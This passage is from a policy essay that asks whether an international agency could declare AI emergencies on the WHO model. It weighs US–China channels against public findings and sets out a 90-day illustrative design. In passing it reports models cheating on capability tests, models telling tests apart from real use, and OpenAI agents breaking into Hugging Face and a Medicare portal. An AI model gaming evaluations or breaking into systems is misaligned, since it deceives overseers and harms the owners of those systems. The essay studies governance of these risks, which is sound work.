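A bigger problem for a capability threshold is that most of these duties apply only after harm has occurred. A model that gained the ability to break into well-defended systems, but had not yet attacked any, would not trigger an incident report. Two provisions apply earlier. Developers who follow the EU's code must estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds their highest current level of risk, so that the authorities can prepare. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. But the authorities would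 not learn from the forecast when a threshold had actually been crossed, and the summary could arrive well after a release as quick as Astra's.

China's rules have a similar gap. Providers of public generative AI services must register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide that sorts AI emergencies into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues judge that the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security, and recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the results. An outside official would therefore have even less information if the jump happened in China.

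Other arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers host "embedded" evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators might get the deep access that METR thinks testers need, and they could see a result on the day it appeared. Their contracts would determine whether they could tell anyone.

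On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor or board committee may find out sooner that a threshold has been crossed, but neither has a duty to tell Australia or Malawi. On 5 September OpenAI promised to share a framework within weeks for reporting attacks by escaped agents (MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026)). Such a framework would cover attacks but not new abilities.

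In the meantime, a state that does not develop advanced AI has little of its own to rely on. Australia has an AI Safety Institute, but Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in September that the country had "no federal oversight of AI models" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026)). Most poorer countries have no AI safety institute.

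### Scientific panels as an early warning

Two international expert groups report to a wide range of states. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel gives states that are not developing advanced AI a much larger role than they have in any company's safety process.

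The panel's task is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It produces one summary report a year for a global meeting of governments, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution gives it no right to test a model or demand a developer's results, so the panel will usually learn of a jump in ability only after the developer has published it.

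The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. Kenya, Nigeria, the United States and China have all had nominees. The report relies on published evidence. The second edition noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, the kind of finding that a health or interior ministry without its own specialists would otherwise miss.

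The two main editions of the International AI Safety Report appeared about a year apart. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. Even a monthly report might have missed Astra. The team also writes for consensus, so in a dispute such as the one over METR's three numbers it would probably describe the disagreement and leave the decision to someone else.

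Both bodies could still make a declaration easier to judge by explaining to governments beforehand what a time horizon measures, how cheating distorts it and why a failed test proves little. A minister in Lilongwe could then read a determination critically on the day it came out. But the evidence for the determination would still have to come from the developer, or from a tester the developer had given access.

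## Would the states that build frontier AI heed a declaration?

Only an AI system's developer, or the government of the country where the developer works, can directly stop the system, however good the evidence that it has crossed a threshold. For frontier AI, that government is usually the American or the Chinese one, and the WHO has had trouble with both.

### Consent is harder to get

Most WHO emergencies have centred on poorer states that wanted help. When the Congolese and Ugandan governments agreed to the declaration of May 2026, they stood to receive money, staff and laboratory equipment. Their agreement let Tedros act before a committee met.

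The United States and China would get little of this from a determination about one of their own AI systems. It could drive away a leading company's customers, and it would reveal to a rival what the system can do. A government also has reason to keep quiet about a system that can break into well-defended networks, because the system is useful to it. The fast route requires the affected state's agreement, so it would probably be unavailable in most AI cases.

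The contrast is not complete, because two of the nine health emergencies involved countries that now build frontier AI. In April 2009 American laboratories found a new influenza virus, H1N1, in two children in California. American officials reported the cases to the WHO on 18 April, and the Director-General declared an emergency a week later. That is encouraging, but frontier AI differs from the virus in that American companies build it and hope to sell it.

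COVID-19 is a less encouraging precedent. In January 2020 the Emergency Committee got most of its data from Chinese officials, who could also put their case to it. Its discussions were private, so outsiders cannot tell how much the officials' presentation swayed the members who wanted to wait. Tedros met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January and declared the emergency two days later, adding that this did not express a lack of confidence in China. A Director-General who depends on one government for the facts has to be polite to it, and an official who depended on the US government for AI test results would be in the same position.

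### Opting out and walking out

A state that rejects an amendment to the IHR by the deadline stays under the old text. Eleven parties did this with the 2024 amendments. The United States announced its rejection in July 2025, objecting that the amendments were vague, had had too little public input, gave the WHO a larger role in emergencies and threatened American sovereignty. The sovereignty objection is weak, since the WHO's recommendations remain non-binding, but it shows that even a body with little authority can provoke a powerful government.

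A country that opts out of international health rules does limited damage, because the rules still work almost everywhere else. But if the United States opted out of an AI scheme, the scheme would lose most of the systems it was meant to cover.

The United States, which had been the WHO's largest government funder, has also moved to leave the organisation itself. President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal, with a year's notice, on his first day back in office in January 2025. By May 2026 the WHO had cut programmes and staff after steep reductions in donor funding, and members' unpaid dues came to nearly $360 million at the end of 2025, according to allAfrica. These figures don't show how much of the shortfall was American, because other members were also in arrears and other donors had cut aid.

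Yet Tedros declared the Ebola emergency the day before the World Health Assembly opened. The WHO could still do this without its largest funder because a declaration costs almost nothing. The response that should follow is expensive, so an unhappy frontier state could do the most harm there.

### Coordination and cooperation

Benvenisti (2020), in *The WHO*, argues that critics of the WHO's handling of COVID-19 blamed the wrong party. He thinks the organisation made mistakes, such as advising against travel bans even after China had locked down Wuhan, but that the deeper fault lies with its member states, which designed it for the wrong kind of problem.

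He distinguishes coordination problems from cooperation problems. In a coordination problem, everybody gains from following the same rule, such as a common unit of measurement, so nobody has to enforce the rule once states have chosen it. In a cooperation problem, each state gains by cheating whatever the others do. For example, one state may pollute a shared lake while its neighbours pay to treat their sewage. A rule then needs monitoring and enforcement. The WHO's founders assumed that governments would follow expert advice once they had it, and provided for neither monitoring nor enforcement. But outbreaks are partly a cooperation problem, because governments conceal disease to avoid trade barriers and hoard equipment when it is scarce.

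Benvenisti does not discuss AI, but his distinction between coordination and cooperation applies well to it. Governments could agree on how to count a model's cheating in a test, because all of them would benefit from comparable figures. That is a coordination problem, and an expert body modelled on the WHO could manage it. Holding back a developer while its foreign competitor carries on is a cooperation problem, and such a body would be as weak as the WHO is at solving it.

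States sometimes cooperate without a strong institution. According to Benvenisti, this is easier when there are few parties, they deal with each other often, they face a single issue and they are equally vulnerable. Global health meets these conditions poorly, because nearly 200 states are involved, pandemics are rare and many interests besides health are at stake. States are also not equally vulnerable, since those where outbreaks begin put others at risk, and the others respond by closing their borders.

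The United States and China do better on some of the conditions. There are only two of them, their companies release new models every few weeks, and each is exposed to attacks that use the other's systems. However, AI is tied to trade, chips and military rivalry, so it is far from a single issue. Between these two powers and everyone else, the vulnerability is almost entirely one-sided. An American system could shut down a hospital in Malawi, and Malawi has nothing comparable to bargain with. The argument therefore gives some hope of a deal between Washington and Beijing, but little reason to expect the deal to protect anyone else.

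### Where the two governments stand

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) He also said in Shenzhen in November that "we have to be careful" with AI. The voluntary White House accord of September leaves the safeguards to the companies that signed it. An American government with these views would be unlikely to accept a foreign official's finding about an American model.

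China sounds more welcoming. On 28 September, reporters asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether talks with the United States were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China would also keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). On 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

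Working through the UN, as China prefers, would at least give a seat to states that don't build frontier AI. But neither Guo nor Xi said that China would accept an outside judgement on a Chinese system, and China gives up little by supporting a UN role while the United States opposes one. China's guide to AI emergencies is a plan for its own officials and gives other countries no right to a warning.

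The two governments have made more progress with each other. Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September their officials held a first formal dialogue on AI as part of regular trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China confirmed both the next day, but wrote "AI" where the Americans had written "SI". The next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one (both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

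Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who led the American side, said in November that either government would be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state news agency Sputnik). The two sides set the next dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. By early December neither government seemed to have announced its outcome, or whether it had taken place.

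The announcements do not define an incident, so a dangerous new ability that has hurt nobody might not count as one. The exchange on testing is closer to capability thresholds. In a 2026 Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a sensible next step, although each government would still judge its own companies.

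Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that a human must always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA points out that neither side put this in a written statement. An unwritten promise is better than none, but other governments cannot check what the two leaders promised or whether they are keeping to it.

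### The case for a private line

Some would say that only a direct line between Washington and Beijing can work in a crisis. Theirs are the only governments that can send police to a frontier developer's offices. A private warning also lets a government admit a problem without humiliating itself, whereas a public accusation invites it to defend its company. And two officials who already know each other can talk within an hour, without convening a committee.

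Public health offers some support for this view. Governments would probably tell the WHO less if the International Health Regulations did not keep early reports confidential, and Worsnop found that fear of trade and travel barriers delays reporting.

The aftermath of SARS also suggests that confronting a powerful government may succeed once but leave an organisation more constrained afterwards. According to Benvenisti, member states used the 2005 revision of the IHR to rein in the WHO after it had publicly shamed China. For example, when the WHO hears of an outbreak from someone other than the affected state, it must now tell that state who the source was, unless it can justify confidentiality. He thinks this discourages whistleblowers. Kreuder-Sonnen regards the same revision as a gain for the WHO. Both have a point, since the Director-General gained a legal power to declare emergencies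 but lost some freedom to act without the state concerned.

The American and Chinese armed forces already run channels of this kind. Their officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and met in Shanghai later that month to review rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). But such channels tend to fail when relations are worst. China cancelled the maritime safety meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, according to the Pentagon, it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

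The AI channel has started amid similar tensions. On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Two weeks later it warned American firms that doing business in China had become riskier, and China accused it of "smearing" (WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). On 4 December Guo warned of a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). Trump and Xi still expected to meet in Miami later that month.

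SARS also provides the strongest evidence against relying on a private line, because Chinese officials at first denied the outbreak. Governments choose what to share over such a line, and a frontier state that discovered a dangerous ability in one of its own models might well prefer to study or use it before telling its main rival. A private line would not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach either, since even a prompt American warning to Beijing would not have reached Canberra.

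### The case for a public finding

The opposite view is that a public determination with published reasons can change behaviour even if it binds nobody. Other governments could restrict the model in their own markets, as the European Union can. A judge hearing a claim against the developer might treat the determination as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Insurers could raise their prices or refuse to cover the model, and customers and investors could go elsewhere. The US and Chinese governments could not easily prevent these responses.

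The WHO's response to SARS in 2003 is the best evidence that states would heed a declaration. Benvenisti reports that the WHO issued travel warnings, sent in experts and gave China an ultimatum, and that the governments involved cooperated. He adds that Indonesia also gave way after the WHO publicly criticised it for refusing to cull infected birds. The WHO could not punish either country itself, but both risked losing visitors and trade.

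The WHO's 2009 announcement of an influenza pandemic was not binding, but European governments and manufacturers had written it into binding vaccine contracts. A bank or hospital buying an AI service could similarly require the supplier, by contract, to suspend a model after an emergency declaration.

Outsiders do respond to a determination, but the official who makes it can't control how, as the travel barriers over Ebola in 2014 showed. After an AI determination, customers might abandon a model whose faults testers had documented for a rival's model that nobody had tested. The evidence from health emergencies is mostly about governments, travellers and vaccine contracts. There is much less evidence about courts and insurers, so the claim that they would respond to an AI determination is largely a prediction.

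It would also be difficult to put pressure on these states. During the SARS outbreak in 2003, China needed visitors and trade, and other powerful states were content for the WHO to press it. The United States has been harder to influence, and its 2026 Ebola travel ban went against the WHO's advice. AI developers need foreign customers, but those customers can't boycott a model that a developer uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were internal.

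A public warning may be the only remedy, though, for models that anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release many such models, and Beijing has been courting other countries with them, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government can recall the downloaded copies. If testers found that such a model could break into hospital networks, a private call from Washington to Beijing would achieve little, and the hospitals would need to know.

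A public determination would probably not stop an American or Chinese developer in the first few days if its government objected. Over the following weeks, it could make ignoring the danger expensive, at least for a company that sells abroad. A private line between governments could work within hours, but only if both wanted it to. A government that expects its private warnings to end up in a public determination will also send fewer of them.

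## How would an AI version work in practice?

Several groups have proposed ways for governments to act together in an AI emergency. Most are clearer about what governments would do than about who would declare the emergency, on what evidence and for how long.

### What the proposals leave open

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) borrows most directly from public health, citing the IHR Emergency Committee as relevant experience. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work for the conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They want states to be able to respond jointly and quickly to a potentially catastrophic risk, for example by suspending dangerous research, halting a model's deployment or freezing funds.

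The committee is an odd model for those steps. It only advises the Director-General, whose recommendations are not binding, whereas the Security Council freezes the funds of people on its sanctions lists. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their colleagues also don't specify who would declare an AI emergency, what test that person would apply, how long the measures would last or who would review them. They do report that 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI.

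An older idea is an international off switch. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a plan aimed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, proposed that a multinational consortium run a "kill switch" consisting of detection, an alarm and a response. If regulators found that risk had passed an acceptable threshold, they would halt development or withdraw a model. Regular drills would measure how long this took, which is the most practical idea in the plan. But the plan leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, for later. It also proposed a worldwide cap on training at 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the figure at which EU law presumes systemic risk, so today's frontier models would be illegal outside the consortium.

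In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four possible institutions, including one that would set safety standards and might monitor compliance. They warned that that institution's standards would struggle to keep up with the technology. An emergency power could help with this, but none of the four is built around one.

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergencies into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose using developers' own capability thresholds in the first two. They also describe a framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, that sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A yellow line is the kind of intermediate level that the WHO lacks. But Zhang and colleagues' proposal is for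 Chinese regulators and gives other countries no part in the decision.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an international trigger. It sets out eight criteria that sort AI incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert and those that need neither. Some incidents automatically qualify for international coordination, even before anyone is known to be hurt. These are a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and a developer losing control of a model. The idea comes from the diseases that states must always report to the WHO. The paper applies the criteria to ten incidents and variations on them. Five of the ten qualified for international coordination, two for an alert and three for neither, including an alleged plot to use the poison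 ricin. These triggers suit a capability threshold better than the reporting laws do, but they still require an incident, so a worrying test score would not set them off.

The British think tank Chatham House argues in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that strong international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. It says governments should therefore draft treaties with agreed red lines beforehand and give AI safety institutes formal roles in a crisis. Existing organisations could also adopt emergency protocols without waiting for every state to agree. The drafters would leave enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty for later, and these are the points a frontier state would be most likely to refuse. Chatham House also observes that emergency authority works quickly where people accept it as legitimate and stalls where they contest it, which is a good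 reason to settle who answers to whom before the first emergency.

The closest thing to a declaration power in 2026 is one clause in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The call asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined thresholds. It doesn't define those thresholds, and someone would still have to determine that a system had crossed one. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call on 21 September. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders had endorsed it, including those of Kenya, South Africa, Australia and Germany, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France.

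The founders are also undecided about where the institution would sit. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Stubb prefers something similar within the UN but wants to keep other options open. Støre would also welcome the G7 and G20 taking up the subject because they are more focused (DC News, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). The G7 could meet faster, but Malawi is not a member.

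Other efforts cover parts of the problem. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). Global Biz Outlook's opinion piece *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* argues that governments already have many of the legal tools they need and lack only agreement on when and how to use them. That may be true inside the United States or the EU, but not in Malawi, which has no legal power over a developer in California.

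### How quickly a review goes out of date

If the length of task the best AI systems can complete doubles every four months, slightly slower than the latest estimates, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/4 in *t* months. This table applies the formula to review periods from ten days to two years, and includes METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time for comparison.

| Time until the review | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
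|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.06-fold | 1.03-fold |
| 90 days | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 11 months (the quickest WHO Ebola inquiry) | 6.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 15 months (the COVID-19 inquiries) | 13-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 24 months (the WHO's influenza review) | 64-fold | 11-fold |

If the best systems could manage a 40-hour task on the day of the determination, they could manage a task of about 67 hours after 90 days and one of 2,560 hours, or 64 working weeks, after two years.

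The last figure assumes a trend that may not hold for two years, so it is not a forecast. The smooth curve also leaves out sudden jumps, which are the main reason for having an emergency power. But even at the slower doubling rate, the best systems would improve elevenfold during a two-year review. The reviewers could improve the procedure for next time, but their report would come far too late to settle whether a particular hold should continue.

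A model's weights don't change while reviewers study it, though better supporting software may make it more capable. By the end of a 90-day review, a rival may have an equally capable model. A hold on only the first developer would then punish that developer for being first and protect few people. OpenAI launched Astra's successor 75 days after Astra, so a 90-day measure that named one model could be out of date before it ended. The determination should therefore cover any system with the dangerous ability, whoever built it.

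### How sure does the official need to be?

An official has to balance the delay caused by waiting for certainty against the needless losses caused by declaring on every rumour. A simple formula shows how a lapse date changes that balance.

Let *p* be the chance that the system really has crossed the threshold. Let *B* be the harm that the interim measures avoid if it has, after subtracting what they cost in that case, and let *C* be their cost if it has not. Declaring brings a gain of *B* with probability *p* and a loss of *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile on average when

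*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or, rearranged, *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, not the units. Suppose that the harm avoided is 100 and that an open-ended measure would do 30 in harm if the alarm were false. The official should then declare when *p* exceeds 30/130, or about 23%. If a lapse date cuts the harm from a false alarm to 10, the required probability falls to 10/110, or about 9%.

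This gives some support to Miotti's complaint that company policies treat a model as safe until testers show that it is dangerous, because the official does not need that much proof to act. However, the formula doesn't support Miotti's remedy of making developers prove that a model is safe, because at a *p* of 0.02 the measure would still do more harm than good.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and the first is the most fragile:

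- **The shorter measure still avoids the harm.** If a measure one-third as long avoids only one-third of the harm, *B* falls to 33, and 10/43 is 0.23 again. The lapse date has then gained nothing. It helps when people can use the time to remove the danger, for example by repairing the software flaws that a model has found. It helps much less with a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon, because no repair makes that knowledge safe.
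- **The cost grows steadily with time.** A developer may lose customers on the first day and never get them back. If half of the original 30 is a loss of this kind, a measure one-third as long costs 20, and the bar is 0.17.
- **Everyone counts the same gains and losses.** Suppose the frontier state bears the whole cost of 10 but only a fifth of the harm. It will want *p* to exceed 10/30, or 0.33. A non-developing state that risks another fifth of the harm and bears a cost of 1 will want a declaration at 0.05. If *p* is 0.2, the two governments will disagree even if they accept the same evidence and neither is being unreasonable.
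- **The official can estimate *p* and *B*.** METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how hard this is for *p*. If officials imagine a large enough catastrophe, almost any suspicion will justify a declaration. At a *B* of 1,000 and a *C* of 10, the bar is just 1%.

The last point is a good reason for the official to publish rough values for *p*, *B* and *C* along with the determination. Critics could then challenge the estimate they think is wrong, and the official could not quietly raise the estimated harm to justify a declaration.

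### An illustrative design

The design below is an illustration, and its details are debatable. The clock starts when a developer, tester or government has evidence that a system may have crossed an agreed threshold. The director of an international agency makes the decision. This could perhaps be the International Artificial Intelligence Agency, for which the National University of Singapore (NUS) has published a proposal.

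| Day | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evidence appears that a system may have crossed a threshold | Developer, tester or government |
| 1 | Notice reaches the director within 24 hours | Developer, or anyone else with evidence |
| 1 to 3 | Consultation for 48 hours | Director, developer and frontier state |
| 3 | A determination with published reasons, or published reasons for declining to make one | Director |
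| 10 | Published views, including any dissent | Committee of independent experts |
| 90 | The measures lapse unless states have confirmed them | Member states |

The 24-hour notice matches the fastest deadline in California's law but would apply before anyone was hurt. The director could choose interim measures only from a list that states had agreed beforehand. The list might include a hold on wider release, a pause in internal use outside a sealed environment and warnings to the people who maintain vulnerable software. A closed list would prevent the kind of drift that produced the WHO's recommendation on wildlife markets. The director could lift the measures early but not renew them.

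The vote would have to happen before day 90, or the measures could lapse without review, as the seabed authority's order against Greenpeace was due to do. On day 3, the director would therefore schedule the vote.

Confirmation would need both a general majority and a majority of the non-developing states. If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, and only the United States and China counted as frontier states, the second condition would add almost nothing. A general majority would be 97 states and a majority of the others 96. The second condition matters only if the frontier states carry extra weight in the general vote, which they would probably demand before joining. Suppose that each has 20% of the total and that the other 191 states share the remaining 60% equally:

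| Position of the United States and China | Other states needed for a general majority | Other states needed for a majority of non-developing states |
|---|---|---|
| Both in favour | 32 | 96 |
| One in favour, one against | 96 | 96 |
| Both against | 160 | 96 |

The larger number in each row applies. Without the second condition, the United States and China could extend a measure with the support of only 32 friendly governments, perhaps to keep a new competitor from a third country off the market. If both opposed an extension, it would need the support of 160 of the other 191 states, so together they could usually block it in practice, though they would have no formal veto.

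### A true crossing

Under this design, OpenAI's doubt about Astra would have triggered the process on 6 August 2026. The director would have published a determination on 9 August, and the committee would have reported on 16 August. The measures would have lapsed on 4 November.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. The agency could therefore have held the model back up to two months longer, and outside experts would have published their view of the evidence 18 days before the actual launch. They might have agreed with OpenAI that its safeguards were good enough, in which case the director could have lifted the hold in time for the launch. Even then, someone other than OpenAI would have made the decision and given reasons for it.

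An extra two months would have helped only if people had used them. GPT-6 Cyber helped to expose hundreds of Linux flaws, which suggests that defenders could use such a period to repair many of the most serious flaws before thousands of customers had access to a similar tool. But maintainers are often volunteers, and a hospital in Lilongwe may take months to install a repair. If many systems were still unrepaired when the states voted on day 90, the states would have a good case for confirming the measures.

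### A false alarm

A declaration about GPT-5.6 Sol could plausibly be a false alarm. Suppose states had set a threshold of 40 hours and the director relied on METR's 71-hour estimate, which leaves out attempts in which the model cheated. The director declares an emergency on day 3. By day 10 the committee has seen how wide the confidence interval is, and most members conclude that the estimate doesn't show that the model crossed the threshold.

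The current design handles false alarms badly. The committee can only advise, so a stubborn director could leave the hold in place for another 80 days. It would help if the measures ended automatically when two-thirds of the committee found that the system had probably not crossed the threshold. The UN Ombudsperson's advice on sanctions works in a similar way. With this rule, a false alarm would last seven days instead of 87.

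A mistaken determination would still harm the developer, because customers might remember the alarm and miss the correction, as they might after a false outbreak report. The agency could reduce this harm by publishing the committee's finding as prominently as the original determination, but some harm would remain.

### A frontier state that objects

Now suppose the evidence concerns an American model and the US government rejects it. Consultation ends after 48 hours without agreement. As under the IHR, the objecting state cannot veto the determination, so the director may still issue the declaration on day 3.

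The objection would be more serious earlier in the process. A government that forbade the developer to send notice could leave the director with only outside evidence, such as a test by the British institute or a break-in that a victim had noticed, and the process might then never start.

If the director did declare an emergency, the developer could ignore the hold as long as its government protected it, leaving only the slower pressure of foreign markets and contracts. The vote on day 90 would then depend on China. If China supported confirmation, the non-developing states would decide the outcome, since 96 of them could extend the measures over American opposition. That would give them more influence than they have in any existing AI forum. It would also invite heavy lobbying, and the American government would suspect China of voting to hurt a competitor. If China sided with the United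 States, the measures would almost certainly lapse.

### The four tests again

Here is how the design does on the tests that the WHO met unevenly, from the position of a state that builds no frontier AI:

| Test | WHO emergency | Illustrative design |
|---|---|---|
| Can the state set off the alarm? | Partly | Partly. It can send a notice, and the director must reply with published reasons by day 3, but it will rarely have the evidence |
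| Can it obtain published reasons? | Mostly | Yes, on day 3 and day 10, apart from details that would help an attacker |
| Can it end or amend the measure? | No | Only with others. If 96 non-developing states withhold their votes, the measures lapse |
| Does it get something? | Sometimes | An early warning and perhaps safer software, but no money |

The design does clearly better on the third test. On the first test, it depends on developers looking for dangerous abilities. A company that tests less has less to report, just as a country with few laboratories finds fewer outbreaks. The notice rule would therefore need to include compulsory testing, which is also part of the Finnish and Norwegian call. On the fourth test, states that do not develop AI could do better by bargaining before they joined, for example for free help repairing hospital software during a hold.

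### A released model cannot be recalled

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. Drills like Miotti's would show how long a withdrawal takes. Gomez and colleagues treat irreversible harm as a reason to escalate in its own right. They assess it in stages, from whether anyone can contain the problem to whether society can return to its earlier state. Nobody can contain a dangerous model that anyone can copy, so it fails at the first stage.

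If a hold before release has a cost of 10 and avoids a harm of 100, the formula puts the bar at 0.09. If the model is already on thousands of computers and the measures can avoid a harm of only 10 at the same cost, the bar rises to 0.5. The best time to declare is therefore just before a developer publishes the weights, and the notice rule should apply before every such release, even when the test results are ambiguous.

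The director can declare again if new evidence appears after a hold on an ordinary model lapses. But a developer can publish a model's weights the day after a hold on publishing them lapses, and the director could then only warn people. For this one measure, states might reasonably let the hold continue until they vote to end it. That would make a false alarm more harmful, and developers that publish their weights, many of them Chinese, would object.

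### Repeated alarms lose force

If the official declares when *p* has only just reached 0.09, ten out of eleven such alarms will be false. Many determinations would rest on stronger evidence, so the overall record would be better, but it would still include a good number of mistakes. After several of them, governments and customers might stop reacting. If half of them ignored the next alarm, the harm avoided would fall from 100 to 50 and the bar for declaring would rise to 0.17. Using the power too readily therefore makes later alarms harder to justify.

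How quickly this would happen is uncertain. The WHO has made few declarations, so its record is a poor guide to an agency that declares often. The backlash after swine flu may have made officials more hesitant over Ebola, which suggests that one unpopular alarm can be enough to make officials hesitate.

A threshold that stays crossed can also lead to repeated declarations. OpenAI has already rated at least two models Critical in cybersecurity, and rival developers will presumably reach that level too. If every new model triggered an emergency, declarations would soon lose their meaning. Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem with harms that never stop, such as psychological damage among users. Under their criteria, such harms would trigger escalation permanently, which they say would make it "meaningless". They suggest copying financial regulators, who act when losses rise abnormally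 above a set tolerance.

For AI thresholds, this means the director would declare one emergency, for the first system to reach a level, and ordinary rules would cover later systems at that level. The director would declare another emergency only for a higher level or an unexpected jump in capability. The 90 days would also be the deadline for writing the ordinary rules. States would probably miss it often, as they have with the Pandemic Agreement, and would then have to choose between extending the emergency and having no rules.

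### Non-developing states judge late

By day 90 a developer may have changed its model, its rivals may have caught up, and the frontier states may have settled matters between themselves. The other governments would then be voting on a situation that others had already shaped. Being left out in this way is already a common complaint. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, when the Security Council discussed the dangers of AI in September 2026, the only speakers from the Global South were representatives of member states.

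Some of the delay is unavoidable, since nobody can consult 191 governments in 48 hours. Non-developing states could have more influence before an emergency, when all states negotiate the thresholds, the list of measures and the roster of experts. They could insist on naming half of the committee, which would give their experts access to the evidence within days. Poor countries would need help to find and pay such experts.

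The vote on day 90 also has a gap, because it takes place only if the director has made a determination. If the director wrongly declines to make one, the developer releases the model and the non-developing states have nothing to vote on. The WHO's record suggests that wrongly declining, or at least delaying for a long time, is the more likely mistake. One remedy, suggested by the rule for challenge inspections, is to let a minority of states start the process. If 48 non-developing states, a quarter of the total, objected to a refusal within a week, the interim measures would take effect until the committee had reported. Frontier states would resist this rule more than any other in the design, because it would let governments that build no frontier AI delay an American or Chinese product against the director's advice.
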